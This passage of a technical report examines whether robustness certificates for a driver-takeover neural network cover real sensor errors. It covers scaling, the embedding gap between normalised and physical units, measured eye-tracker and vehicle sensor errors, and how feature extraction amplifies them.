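√(5² + 0.5 × 0.5 × 15²) ≈ 9.0 mph

At the same radius, the certificate now allows a speed error a third larger, but only if the developers compute the scaling constants after upsampling. The deployer therefore needs to know which step came first.

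Filling in missing values has the opposite effect. DeepTake dropped a data stream only if more than half of it was missing. If half of a feature's values are missing and are replaced with the overall mean, the standard deviation falls to √0.5, or 71%, of its former value. The physical box would therefore be smaller if the eye tracker often lost the pupil during the study.

Min-max scaling is more sensitive to outliers than scaling by the standard deviation because it depends only on the minimum and maximum. If speeds run from 0 to 55 mph and one faulty reading of 110 mph stays in the training data, the range doubles, and so does the physical error that a given radius allows. Among thousands of readings, the same fault would barely change the standard deviation.

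### Points in the ball that cannot occur

A uniform ball includes every combination of small changes, whether or not a car could produce it. Lane type, for example, is a category that developers have to code as a number, say 0 for one type and 1 for another. If the two types are equally common, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a radius of 0.0265 around a true value of 1 covers values from 0.987 to 1.013, of which only 1 corresponds to a lane type.

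The only possible error in a two-valued feature is confusing the two types, which moves the feature by a whole step from 0 to 1 or back. On the standardised scale, that step is at least 2 units, because the standard deviation of a two-valued feature is at most 0.5. Two units is 75 times the mean radius and three times the largest radius in the 2021 analysis. The certificates therefore cover many meaningless values of the feature but not this error.

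Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, discuss the same difficulty with yes-or-no inputs. A user can require the input to be exactly 0 or exactly 1, but each such either-or condition adds a lot of computation to the verifier's search. Most users therefore allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97.

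Counts raise a similar problem. DeepTake's time to first fixation takes whole numbers from 1 to 90. At the mean radius, the certificate covers a change of at most 1.2 in this feature, or an estimated 0.7 if the values are spread evenly. Whether it covers a miscount by one therefore depends on the standard deviation, which can't be determined from the ranges.

Other impossible points come from linked features. DeepTake's two lane distances seem to be an example. The smallest distance on the right and the largest on the left add up to 3.53 m, the largest on the right and the smallest on the left add up to 3.42 m, and the simulated lane was 3.5 m wide. The simulator therefore probably measured both distances from the same point on the car, so one shrinks as the other grows. The uniform ball includes points where both distances grow, by up to 2.2 and 2.4 cm, as if the lane were 4.6 cm wider.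 Similarly, a person's pupils normally widen and narrow together, but the ball includes points where one grows by 0.09 mm while the other shrinks by 0.09 mm.

On a real road, such readings are more plausible than a fractional lane type. A camera that estimates each lane edge separately can misjudge both in the same direction, and an eye tracker can make different errors for the two eyes. A deployer has to decide which combinations of readings the car's sensors cannot produce, and there may be fewer of these than combinations that are physically impossible for the road or the driver.

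Impossible points in the ball can make the certified radius too small, although the proof remains valid because it also covers all the real points. For example, a network might output "slow" whenever the two lane distances add up to more than 3.52 m, in a simulator where they always add up to 3.50 m. No drive could trigger that output, but a verifier would find that it appears when each distance grows by about 1 cm and, with the even-spread estimates, would limit the radius to about 0.02. Excluding such points from the perturbation set avoids this reduction.

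### The embedding gap

A deployer can avoid the conversion altogether if the supplier states the property in physical units from the start. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, explain why this is less simple than it sounds. They divide the proof that a system containing a network is safe into three statements:

1. The network satisfies a property of its normalised inputs and outputs.
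2. Any network that satisfies this property also satisfies, together with its scaling, a property in physical units.
3. Any system whose network and scaling satisfy the physical property is safe.

Verifiers such as Marabou can prove the statement about the network alone, and the 2021 certificates are statements of this kind. Engineers can use interactive theorem provers for the statement about the whole system. In these programs, a person constructs a proof and the computer checks each step. Neither kind of tool is suited to linking normalised and physical properties, and Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for doing so the "embedding gap".

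The gap comes partly from file formats. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot et al., 2025) points out that software usually normalises inputs at runtime, outside the network. VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, describes limits on the network's inputs and outputs but cannot express the normalisation step. Someone with the network and query files can therefore rerun the proof without learning how many millimetres 0.03 represents.

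### Putting the scaling inside the network

For standard and min-max scaling, a developer can close this part of the gap with a little algebra. A unit in the first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant b:

Σ wᵢzᵢ + b

Replacing each zᵢ with (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ gives

Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)xᵢ + (b − Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ)

This is again a weighted sum plus a constant, so the developer can divide each first-layer weight by its feature's standard deviation, adjust the constant, and get a network that takes millimetres and miles per hour directly. Doing this to the toy classifier gives the rule 4p + 0.1s > 20.6. Alberti and colleagues' platform, CAISAR, automates the step. A user writes the normalisation into the specification, and CAISAR builds it into the network that the verifier receives.

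Once the scaling is part of the network, the query needs a separate limit for each feature, such as 0.1 mm for pupil size and 0.5 mph for speed. A uniform radius of 0.03 would allow changes of 0.03 mm in pupil size, 0.03 mph in speed and 0.03 of a pixel, which is as arbitrary as before. Marabou accepts a different range for each input, so a supplier could also keep the original network and divide each physical limit by the feature's standard deviation. The proof would be the same, but a mistake in one of the 25 divisions would be easy to miss.

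### Vehicle's car on a windy road

Vehicle is a language for writing such properties in physical units, with a compiler that turns them into Marabou queries. Its developers demonstrate it on a simulated car that drives along a straight road 6 m wide in a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's sideways distance from the centre of the road. At each time step, a network receives the current reading and the previous one and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

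The system should satisfy the following property: if the wind never shifts by more than 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25 m, the car never leaves the road. For this, the network has to satisfy a condition on its current reading x and previous reading y. Whenever both are between −3.25 and 3.25 m,

−1.25 < network(x, y) + 2x − y < 1.25

Both limits come from the physical situation. The road extends 3 m on each side of the centre, and an error of 0.25 m can turn a true position of 3 m into a reading of 3.25 m. The 1.25 follows from the equations of motion. In this model, the car's next position is

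network(x, y) + 2x − y − 2 × (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + (wind shift)

At worst, the sensor errors add 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 m and the wind adds 1 m. The car will stay within 3 m of the centre if everything else adds at most 3 − 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 m.

The network itself takes numbers between 0 and 1, which stand for positions between −4 and 4 m. The user writes this scaling into the specification as a function, (x + 4)/8, and states the condition in metres. Daggitt and colleagues print the resulting queries in the 2025 version of their paper. The limits of ±3.25 m become 0.09375 and 0.90625. With scaled readings x₀ and x₁ and network output y₀, Marabou has to search for a case in which

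16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75

The 5.25 is the original 1.25 plus 4, because x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, so 2x − y = 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. If Marabou finds no solution to either query, the condition in metres holds. A road engineer can check 3.25 and 1.25 against the width of the road, which would be hard to do with 0.09375 and 5.25.

Vehicle then passes the condition in metres to Agda, an interactive theorem prover, where Daggitt and colleagues proved that the condition keeps the car on the road. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network after verification. CAISAR's developers say that their platform also bridges the embedding gap, but Daggitt and colleagues disagree. Either tool will do for a deployer who only wants limits in physical units, but Vehicle has the advantage of a link to a proof about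 the whole system.

### What physical units do not settle

Daggitt and colleagues describe their car as a toy scenario, but others have since applied the method to drug delivery. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents a system in which a network makes predictions from a patient's data. The paper defines the normalisation in Vehicle, combines it with the network, and states the property for realistic patient values.

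Vehicle relies on Marabou for verification, and Marabou can check only linear constraints. Standard and min-max scaling are linear. If a user writes a specification with a non-linear constraint, such as one on the product of two measurements, Vehicle reports an error instead of producing queries for Marabou. Even in physical units, a limit on a feature applies to the feature rather than to individual sensor readings, and a mean over 10 seconds of pupil data can have a very different error from a single reading.

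Vehicle's specification language does not check whether units are correct. In a tutorial, Vehicle's developers verify a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They require that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 m straight ahead and approaching. The verifier Marabou finds a counterexample, which Vehicle reports in physical units as a distance of 1,799.99 m, an angle of 0.057 radians, and speeds of 980 and 960 m/s. Without the conversion, the distance would have been reported as −0.299. But 980 m/s is almost three times the speed of sound, so the figures are more likely to be in feet and feet per second. The units appear in the specification only as comments, which the compiler ignores, so an engineer has to catch such a mistake by checking whether the converted values are plausible.

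The choice of limits is the larger problem. Daggitt and colleagues assumed a sensor error of at most 0.25 m, and their proof holds only under that assumption. If the real sensor can be off by 0.3 m, the worst case is 1.25 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 = 3.15 m, and the proof no longer guarantees that the car stays on the road. The sensor may also report positions up to 3.3 m, for which nobody has verified the network. Vehicle would accept any figure for the sensor error, and only measurements of the sensor can show which is correct.

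## Measuring the errors of driver and vehicle sensors

To judge whether a certificate covers real sensor errors, a deployer needs to know how large those errors are and what form they take. A figure such as "accurate to 1°" gives only the size. An eye tracker that always reads 1° too far left and one that scatters its readings by 1° give a network quite different inputs. These are the main kinds of error:

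| Error | Example in a car | Symmetric? | Bounded? | Shared between channels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | gaze readings jitter while the driver looks at one spot | usually | no | usually not |
| Rounding | steering angle arrives in steps of 0.1° | yes, if the sensor rounds to the nearest step | yes, half a step | no |
| Constant bias | crooked glasses shift every gaze reading to the left | no | only if someone checks it | often |
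| Slow drift | the glasses slide down the nose during a long drive | no | no, it can keep growing | often |
| Delay | the distance to a hazard arrives 100 ms late | no | yes, if both the delay and the rate of change have limits | often |
| Lost data | the camera loses the driver's eyes during a shoulder check | no value to compare | only by the feature's range | yes, for all eye signals |
| Artefact | a hand movement looks like a heartbeat in the pulse signal | no | only by the sensor's range | often, for sensors on the same wrist |

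An error is symmetric if readings are as likely to be too high as too low, and bounded if it has a largest possible size. Engineers usually model random noise with a bell curve, which has no largest value, so "plus or minus three standard deviations" on a data sheet is not a bound. In this model, about 0.27% of readings fall outside that range, or roughly one every six seconds for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second.

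A deployer who tests one channel at a time can easily miss errors with a common cause. For example, when glasses slip, the horizontal and vertical gaze readings change together. Test recordings therefore need to cover all channels at the same time.

An unusual reading can be correct. If bright light makes a driver's pupils shrink and the tracker measures the smaller size correctly, the sensor error is zero, even if the network's training data included no pupils that small.

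### Gaze accuracy in the laboratory

Eye-tracking researchers use three measures of data quality. Niehorster, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers*, define accuracy as the closeness of the reported gaze to the actual gaze, and precision as the closeness of repeated readings to one another. Data loss is the percentage of expected readings that are missing:

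data loss = 100 × (expected readings − valid readings) / expected readings

In one test of the Tobii Pro Glasses 2, the model that the Virginia drivers wore, nine people stood 1.5 m from a printed grid and looked at its centre. The average error was 0.8° when they kept still, 1.0° when they recited vowels, 1.1° when they raised their eyebrows, and 1.4° to 1.5° when they moved the glasses by 1 to 2 cm. One of the side tasks in the Virginia simulator was talking with the experimenter, so 1.0° is probably a better estimate than 0.8° for the error during those conversations. *Development and validation of a new methodological platform*, a paper on eating research, cites a larger average error of 1.42° for the same glasses, with a precision of 0.34°.

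Results for one eye tracker do not carry over to another. SMI's glasses had an error of 1.0° when the wearer kept still, almost as low as Tobii's, but 15° to 26° when the wearer moved the glasses. Errors also depend on the tracker's settings. In the Tobii glasses' optional 100 Hz mode, Niehorster and colleagues often saw a saw-tooth pattern of a third of a degree to one degree. The pattern was absent at 50 Hz, and they thought it unlikely to come from the eye.

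None of the nine people wore spectacles, so the figures don't cover drivers who do. They are also averages of each person's median error, and half of a person's readings are worse than the median. To compare the error with a certificate, a deployer needs a much higher percentile, such as the error that 99% of readings stay below.

### Gaze accuracy on the road

Errors are larger in a moving car. In *Analyzing Gaze During Driving*, Kunst, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) had 20 people wear a Pupil Labs head-mounted tracker while driving a 60 km route around Darmstadt by day and by night. The median error was 2.86° by day and 2.45° at night. They attribute the difference to sunlight, because the tracker uses infrared light and the infrared in sunlight can cause reflections or overexpose its eye cameras. An older Pupil Labs setup had an error of 1.8° in the Lund laboratory when the wearer kept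 still, so driving may have added about a degree, though the hardware and software differed.

*From Laboratory to Road* (Engel and Flohr, October 2026) separates bias from noise in gaze measurements made on the road. One driver looked at the licence plates of other vehicles and said aloud which vehicle each plate belonged to. In 41 scenes, the mean angle between the plate and the measured gaze direction was 4.58°. Engel and Flohr then estimated a constant offset from indoor recordings of the same driver and subtracted it from the road data. This reduced the error in every scene and lowered the mean to 1.10°.

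Most of this driver's error was therefore bias from the way the glasses sat on the head. Indoors, the glasses had a mean error of 4.08°, but the readings for each target had a median spread of only 0.31°. Measuring only the spread would have underestimated the error by a factor of 13. The offset also varied between sessions, so a correction measured in one session may be wrong in the next. Within a session, it varied slightly across the view, with a median sideways bias of 0.22° near the centre and 0.74° towards the edge. Brightness changes increased the spread by 40 to 50%. The results show that removing bias can matter far more than reducing noise, but with only one driver, they can't show how much the offset differs between people.

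### From degrees to pixels

DeepTake records gaze position in pixels, while these studies report degrees. To convert between them, a deployer must know which image the pixels belong to. If they belong to the simulator's monitor, the conversion depends on the screen's size and its distance from the eyes. For example, a 30-inch widescreen monitor is about 66 cm wide. At a viewing distance of 1.3 m, one degree covers 2.3 cm, or about 66 of the 1,920 pixels across the screen.

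If the pixels belong to the camera on the glasses, one degree covers far fewer of them, because the camera sees a wider area. Shabani and Farhani (2026) used such a camera in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, and in their results 175.7 pixels correspond to 10.5°, about 17 pixels per degree. An error of 1.0° would therefore be 66 pixels on the monitor but about 17 in an image like theirs. The Tobii glasses also record video at 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, so the resolution alone isn't enough to tell which image the DeepTake developers meant.

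### Dashboard cameras

Cameras behind the wheel or on the windscreen do not slip as eye-tracking glasses can, but they are further from the eyes. *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, a simulator study, reports that Smart Eye gives a typical accuracy of 0.5° to 1.0° for one of its camera systems under recommended conditions. A deployer should treat this range as the best case, because a driver on the road may be wearing sunglasses, facing low sun or looking at a side mirror. Shabani and Farhani cite an error of about 187 pixels on a 1,920 × 1,080 road view for DGAZE, which estimates gaze from images of the driver's face and eyes.

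A camera's error in pupil size can depend on gaze direction. A round pupil looks about 6% narrower from an angle of 20°, so software that measured only its width would record a 4.0 mm pupil as 3.76 mm. The error always makes the pupil look smaller and grows as the driver's gaze turns further from the camera.

### Missing eye data

Excluding blinks, the Tobii glasses lost about 4% of readings in the Lund tests, mostly when people looked at the top row of targets. In the driving simulator used for *A multimodal dataset for various forms of distracted driving*, the eye tracker failed to report about 20% of gaze points even in drives without physical distractions. That count includes blinks and glances away from the screen, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

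Shabani and Farhani recorded ten drivers on the road for 10.5 hours with a tracker on the windscreen. It lost the driver's head for 8.5% of the time, or about 54 minutes, mostly during large head turns such as shoulder checks and mirror glances. If the 2,047 interruptions they report account for all of that time, they lasted 1.6 seconds on average. If the same 8.5% were single readings lost at random, software could easily fill the gaps from the readings on either side. Instead, the tracker missed whole glances, often when the driver's attention mattered most.

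The drivers also wore head-mounted trackers, which showed where they were looking during the interruptions. When software fills a gap in the signal, the lost data become errors in value. Repeating the last valid gaze position until the signal returned gave an error of 334 pixels, averaged over the drivers' medians. The best forecasting method reduced this to 176 pixels, or 10.5°, still several times the error of a working head-mounted tracker.

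Published loss figures are often too low because researchers discard their worst recordings. Pakdamanian and colleagues dropped three of 20 drivers, as the first section described. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (Chen, Li and Chen, 2026), a laboratory study of takeover warnings, excluded three of 24 participants because the tracker had captured less than 75% of their data. The developers of *GlassesValidator*, a quality-testing tool, left out four recordings with losses of 16 to 31%. *Effectiveness of a time to fixate for fitness to drive evaluation*, a study of neurological patients, excluded 35 of 91 recordings, most of them for tilted glasses, missing data or gaze that was lost or frozen. Deployers can't exclude drivers in this way, so they have to count these cases.

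Frozen gaze needs a separate check because the tracker keeps sending a plausible value that no longer changes, which a count of missing readings would not include. Real readings jitter slightly even during a steady fixation, so software can flag a signal that stays exactly constant for too long.

### Speed and the speedometer rule

For speed, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025) provides an example of an error that the law allows in one direction only. If V₁ is the displayed speed and V₂ the true speed, an approved vehicle must satisfy

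0 ≤ V₁ − V₂ ≤ 0.1 × V₂ + 4 km/h

The speedometer may never show less than the true speed, but it may show up to 10% plus 4 km/h more. At a true speed of 80 km/h, it may display anything from 80 to 92 km/h. A deployer who has only a displayed speed of 80 km/h can conclude that the true speed is between (80 − 4)/1.1 = 69.1 km/h and 80 km/h. For later checks on cars from the production line, the 4 km/h allowance rises to 6 km/h, which lowers the smallest possible true speed to 67.3 km/h.

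This rule governs the speed displayed to the driver. A takeover network would more likely read speed from the car's internal data bus, where the formula does not apply. Manufacturers can satisfy the rule by adding a margin to the internal value before displaying it, so the internal value may be more accurate. A supplier therefore has to specify whether the network receives the internal or the displayed speed. A network trained on a simulator's exact speed but given the displayed speed would receive readings up to about 7 mph too high for a car at 47 mph.

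The same regulation allows the odometer an error of ±4% of the true distance. Approval tests of both instruments cover only a small part of normal use. UNECE specifies an unladen vehicle with a 75 kg driver and tyres of a type normally fitted, at normal pressure. As tyres wear, the wheels get smaller and turn more often per kilometre. If a tyre with a radius of 320 mm loses 6 mm of tread, a speed computed from wheel rotation will be about 2% too high, or 0.9 mph at 47 mph. This bias grows over months and disappears when the owner replaces the tyres.

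### Steering, lane position and distance to a hazard

Steering-angle sensors have a rounding error and an offset. If the signal arrives in steps of 0.1° and the sensor rounds to the nearest step, rounding adds an error of at most 0.05° either way. If the sensor always rounds down, the reading can be almost 0.1° too low but never too high. The offset is the angle the sensor reports when the wheels point straight ahead. To find it, an engineer can drive along the same strip of a test track in both directions and average the readings, so the effect of the surface's sideways slope cancels out.

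When a camera measures lane position, a single error in its assumed height or direction changes the measured distances to both lane edges. Suppose the software assumes that the camera is 1.30 m above the road, but a heavy load has lowered it to 1.27 m. On a flat road, the software will overestimate every sideways distance by a factor of 1.30/1.27. If the car is in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, both lane edges will seem 4 cm further away than they are. If the camera instead points 0.1° too far to one side, lane markings 10 m ahead will seem to shift sideways by 1.7 cm, so one measured distance grows and the other shrinks.

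The error in the measured distance to a hazard depends strongly on the type of sensor. A single camera can infer distance from the point where the hazard meets the road. Seen from a height of 1.3 m, a point 100 m away is only 0.74° below the horizon. If the software does not correct for the car's tilt, a 0.1° dip of the nose raises the estimate to 115 m and a 0.1° rise lowers it to 88 m, so equal tilts cause unequal errors. Kunst and colleagues cite measurements of real cars that tilted by up to 1.8° under braking, so such a camera system has to correct for tilt. Radar avoids this problem because it computes distance from the travel time of an echo, but it may receive an echo from a different object, such as a sign or a neighbouring car.

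### Delay

A late reading is wrong by the amount the true value has changed since it was measured. At 47 mph, a car travels 2.1 m in 100 ms. If the car is approaching a stationary hazard at that speed, a distance reading that arrives 100 ms late is always too large, by 2.1 m. The same delay causes no error in the reading of a constant steering angle.

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) compared delay with other faults in a simulated model-scale car crossing traffic. In 2,000 scenarios with perfect measurements, the car had 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented. A delay of 50 ms raised the number to 578, and 100 ms raised it to 969. With random noise there were 289, and with 5% of readings missing there were 334. The comparison depends on the amount of noise simulated, and 100 ms is a long time for a car 0.51 m long that moves at about 3 m/s. A takeover network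 that uses ten seconds of data may also be less sensitive to delay than a controller that steers around obstacles. But a deployer who measured only noise would miss delay, which caused most of the extra collisions in this simulation.

Separate sensor clocks can also drift apart. If one clock runs fast by 50 parts per million, its time stamps are 0.18 seconds ahead after an hour. Shabani and Farhani estimated a fixed offset and a steady drift between their two trackers' clocks for every recording.

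### Pulse and skin conductance

Unlike the verified takeover network, DeepTake uses pulse and skin features. Its wearable sensor shines infrared light into the skin and detects heartbeats from changes in the reflected light. The sensor takes a reading every 3.9 ms (256 per second), which limits how precisely the software can time each beat unless it interpolates. Movement can cause far larger errors. If the heart beats once a second and a hand movement hides one beat, the software measures an interval of two seconds instead of one.

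Skin conductance rises in short peaks when a stressed person sweats. The smallest peaks in the DeepTake data measure 0.01 microsiemens, so noise or a shifting electrode could produce a false peak of that size. Pakdamanian and colleagues placed the wearable pulse and skin-conductance sensor on each driver's left side to reduce errors from movement, since the drivers used the tablet on their right, but drivers in ordinary traffic can't be expected to keep one hand still.

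A wrist sensor's error depends so much on movement that a single average error has little value. A deployer should check the sensor's pulse readings against chest electrodes, and its skin conductance readings against a second, firmly attached pair of electrodes. The deployer should make both comparisons once while the driver sits still and again while the driver steers or uses a phone.

### How to measure the errors

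Measuring a sensor's accuracy requires a reference that is clearly more accurate than the sensor. UNECE requires the instrument that checks a speedometer to be accurate to 0.5%, which is 0.24 mph at 47 mph. That is accurate enough to check a tolerance of several miles per hour, but not one of a few tenths, like those in the converted certificate.

Gaze error can be measured by having people look at targets in known positions. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, put numbered stickers on the windscreen, mirrors and dashboard of a car. Each of 125 people looked at the stickers one at a time, for three seconds each, and read the numbers aloud while an infrared camera behind the steering wheel recorded their face. The stickers were outside this camera's view, so the researchers measured their positions with a second, temporary camera and aligned the two cameras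 using a transparent chessboard placed between them. People repeated the task with different head movements. Many also repeated it wearing glasses or masks, and a few wore sunglasses. A deployer could use the same method to measure the error separately for each of these conditions.

A tracker should be tested on different targets from those used to calibrate it, since it tends to do best at the points it was adjusted to. Kunst and colleagues placed markers in pairs, up to 57 m from the car, and used one of each pair for calibration and the other for the test. They also repeated the test after the drive. *Gaze, visual, myoelectric, and inertial data of grasps for intelligent prosthetics* reports similar checks of Tobii glasses against a known target at the beginning and end of exercises. A difference between the two tests reveals drift, but Niehorster and colleagues warn that a brief slip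 between them can go unnoticed.

To tell noise from drift, an engineer can record a constant state for a long time, for example with the steering wheel clamped at a known angle. The average difference from that angle is the bias. If the remaining error is only independent noise with standard deviation σ, the averages of blocks of n readings should vary with a standard deviation of

σ / √n

At 20 readings a second, a ten-second block contains 200 readings. With σ = 0.1°, the block averages should vary by about 0.007°. If they vary by 0.05°, the sensor also drifts.

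Another check is the size of the jumps between successive readings. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the root mean square of the jumps is √2 × σ, about 1.4 times the overall spread. A much smaller ratio means that the signal changes slowly or that software has smoothed it. The Tobii glasses had fairly small jumps but a larger spread, and Niehorster and colleagues could not rule out that Tobii filters the signal. Smoothing makes a sensor look less noisy but can add delay. For example, averaging the latest five readings at 50 Hz delays the signal by 40 ms.

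People cannot hold their eyes perfectly still, so a gaze test always includes some real eye movement, and head movement complicates the test further. In *Evaluating the Tobii Pro Glasses 2 and 3*, Onkhar, Dodou and de Winter (2023) tested 36 people seated with a chinrest, seated without one, and walking, which helps isolate the effect of movement. *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) gives an up-to-date overview of ways to determine data quality.

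Measuring data loss requires a log from ordinary driving. For each gap, the log should record the start, the length, the channels affected, the head angle before the loss and the brightness in the car. It should also store the original readings, before any software fills gaps or changes the sampling rate. Pakdamanian and colleagues report 60 readings a second from the Tobii glasses, although the 2020 tests describe modes of 50 and 100. Software may have resampled the signal, in which case some of the readings are interpolated.

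### Why simulator signals are cleaner

A simulator computes the car's speed, lane position and distance to a hazard in order to draw the road, and it can save these values as data. No sensor measures them, so they have no errors from tyre wear, camera tilt or false echoes. The Virginia simulator did record steering angle from a sensor in a gaming wheel, but the simulated car followed the same signal. If the sensor was off by 2°, the error also affected how the car turned, so the recorded angle still matched the car's movement.

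The eye tracker was a real instrument, but it was used in easy conditions. The sun was a picture on a monitor, the seat did not vibrate, and the drivers had no reason to look over their shoulders at real traffic. A network trained on such data has had little opportunity to learn to tolerate the sensor errors that occur on the road, and a deployer cannot estimate those errors from the data.

### Error sizes by channel

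The error sizes below include measured values, legal limits and the worked examples from this section. A deployer should replace the worked examples with measurements from the car in question.

| Channel | Error | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze, Tobii Pro Glasses 2 | total error | 0.8° still, 1.0° speaking, 1.4–1.5° with glasses moving | measured indoors, Niehorster and colleagues (2020) |
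| Gaze, head-worn tracker | total error | 2.86° by day, 2.45° at night | measured on the road, Kunst and colleagues |
| Gaze, head-worn tracker | total error before and after removing bias | 4.58° and 1.10° | measured on the road with one driver, Engel and Flohr |
| Eye data, Tobii Pro Glasses 2 | loss | about 4%, without blinks | measured indoors, Niehorster and colleagues (2020) |
| Eye data, windscreen tracker | loss | 8.5% of driving time | measured on the road, Shabani and Farhani |
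| Pupil size, camera | bias | 0.24 mm too small for a 4 mm pupil at 20° | worked example |
| Displayed speed | one-sided bias | 0 to 12 km/h too high at a true 80 km/h | legal limit, UNECE |
| Speed from wheel rotation | slow drift | 2% too high after 6 mm of tyre wear | worked example |
| Steering angle | rounding | ±0.05° for steps of 0.1° | worked example |
| Steering angle | offset | differs between cars | test-track measurement needed |
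| Lane distances, camera | shared bias | both 4 cm too large if the camera is 3 cm lower | worked example |
| Distance to hazard, camera | tilt | 12 m too short to 15 m too long at 100 m, for 0.1° | worked example |
| Distance to hazard, any sensor | delay | 2.1 m too long for 100 ms at 47 mph | worked example |
| Distance to hazard, radar | noise and false echoes | differs between sensors | road measurement needed |
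| Pulse | artefact | 1 second for one missed beat at 60 beats a minute | worked example |
| Skin conductance | noise and artefacts | differs with movement | measurement at rest and while moving needed |

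## Tracing sensor errors through feature extraction to the network's input

A certificate covers changes in the feature vector, but a sensor error enters the system several steps earlier. Between the sensor and the network, software removes outliers, fills gaps, smooths the signal, cuts it into 10-second windows, detects events such as heartbeats and computes features from them. An error can shrink or grow at each step. Unless the supplier has verified this software together with the network, the deployer has to determine how it changes errors.

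In some of these steps, such as averaging, doubling the error in every reading doubles the error in the result. Other steps are discontinuous, so a tiny change in the input can make the output jump. Pakdamanian and colleagues removed outliers from DeepTake's signals and filled missing values with means, but they do not state their outlier threshold. Suppose it was three standard deviations from the mean. In the invented pupil data from the first section, the mean is 3.5 mm and the standard deviation is 0.5 mm, so the software would discard readings above 5 mm. If a driver's pupils measure 4.99 mm throughout the window and the tracker reads 0.02 mm too high, every reading becomes 5.01 mm, and the software replaces them all with 3.5 mm. A sensor error of 0.04 standard deviations moves the normalised feature from almost 3 to 0.

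### What averaging removes

Averaging is the favourable case because it reduces random noise. As in the previous section's test for drift, independent noise with standard deviation σ shrinks to σ/√n in the average of n readings. DeepTake's eye tracker supplies 600 readings in a 10-second window, so random noise of 0.1 mm in each pupil reading becomes 0.1/√600, or about 0.004 mm, in the window's average. On the normalised scale this is 0.008, less than a third of the verified network's mean certified radius of 0.0265. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, so a bias of 0.05 mm in every reading remains 0.05 mm in the average. That is 0.1 on the normalised scale, almost four times the radius.

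The n in the formula counts independent readings, and there may be far fewer of these than rows in the dataset. Pakdamanian and colleagues report 2,560 observations per window for all signals, the rate of the fastest sensor. For the eye tracker, the extra rows contain no new measurements, so dividing by √2560 would make the error look half as large as it is. Neighbouring readings also tend to have similar errors. If the correlation between one error and the next is ρ = 0.9 and fades steadily after that, the 600 readings reduce noise only as well as

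n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) ≈ 32

independent ones. The error in the average is then 0.018 mm, or 0.036 on the normalised scale, which is more than the mean radius.

### One missed heartbeat

DeepTake's pulse features show how much damage a single event can do. (The verified network has no pulse features, so this example concerns DeepTake alone.) One of them, RMSSD, measures how much the time between heartbeats varies. If d₁ to dₘ are the differences between each beat-to-beat interval and the next,

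RMSSD = √((d₁² + … + dₘ²) / m)

At 72 beats a minute, the interval is 833 ms, and a 10-second window contains about 12 beats, which give 11 intervals and 10 differences. If the sensor misses a beat in the middle of the window, two intervals merge into one of 1,667 ms and nine differences remain. Two of these are about 833 ms, one on the way into the long interval and one on the way out. If the rest are close to zero,

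RMSSD = √(2 × 833² / 9) ≈ 390 ms

The range in DeepTake's feature table is 25 to 43 ms. DeepTake uses min-max scaling for pulse features, so the training values would run from 0 to 1 and the missed beat would produce a scaled value of about 20.

However, the printed range may be too narrow. The same table gives 18 to 28% for pNN50, the share of differences larger than 50 ms. With ten differences in a window, this share can only be a multiple of 10%, and a range based on single windows would almost certainly include some zeros. The table may therefore list averages over longer periods. If the real limits for RMSSD were 10 and 100 ms, the missed beat would move the feature by about four times the width of the range instead of 20 times, which would still put it far outside the training data.

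The calculation also assumes that the software keeps the long interval. DeepTake used HeartPy, an open-source toolkit that would normally reject it. According to HeartPy's *Algorithm functioning*, the toolkit first adjusts its detection threshold to find the most regular series of beats, which may recover a faint beat. It then ignores any interval that differs from the mean by more than 30% or 300 ms, whichever is larger. In the example, the long interval raises the mean to 917 ms, so the upper limit is 1,217 ms and HeartPy rejects the 1,667 ms interval. HeartPy's code also rejects the beat at the end of the long interval, which removes the following interval too. This leaves six of the original ten differences, so RMSSD stays roughly right but depends on less data.

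This rule offers less protection against a beat in the wrong place. If a hand movement distorts the pulse wave and the software places one beat 100 ms late, the intervals on either side become 933 and 733 ms. Both are within the limits of 533 and 1,133 ms. For a driver with a true RMSSD of 34 ms, the approximate results are:

| Fault in the window | Does HeartPy's rule catch it? | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|
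| none | – | 34 ms |
| one beat missed, no rejection rule | – | 390 ms |
| one beat missed, HeartPy's rule | yes | near 34 ms, from six differences |
| one beat 100 ms late | no | 85 ms |
| one beat 200 ms late | no | 160 ms |

HeartPy's *Heart Rate Analysis* reports a simulation that supports this. In 10,000 runs, the developers either deleted 5, 10 or 20% of the hand-marked beats in a pulse recording or moved the same share by about 1 to 100 ms. Misplaced beats distorted the variability measures far more than missing ones, although the simulation excluded every interval that spanned a deleted beat, which assumes that the software can detect every gap. The average heart rate hardly changed. A late beat lengthens one interval by as much as it shortens the next, so the two errors cancel in an average but not in a sum of squares.

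For the same reason, more data do not remove the upward bias that random timing errors add to RMSSD, even when the errors are equally likely to be early or late. If each beat has an independent timing error with standard deviation τ, each difference between successive intervals combines the errors of three beats, with the middle one counted twice, and the average squared difference rises by 6τ². A τ of 10 ms raises an RMSSD of 34 ms to about 42 ms, however long the recording.

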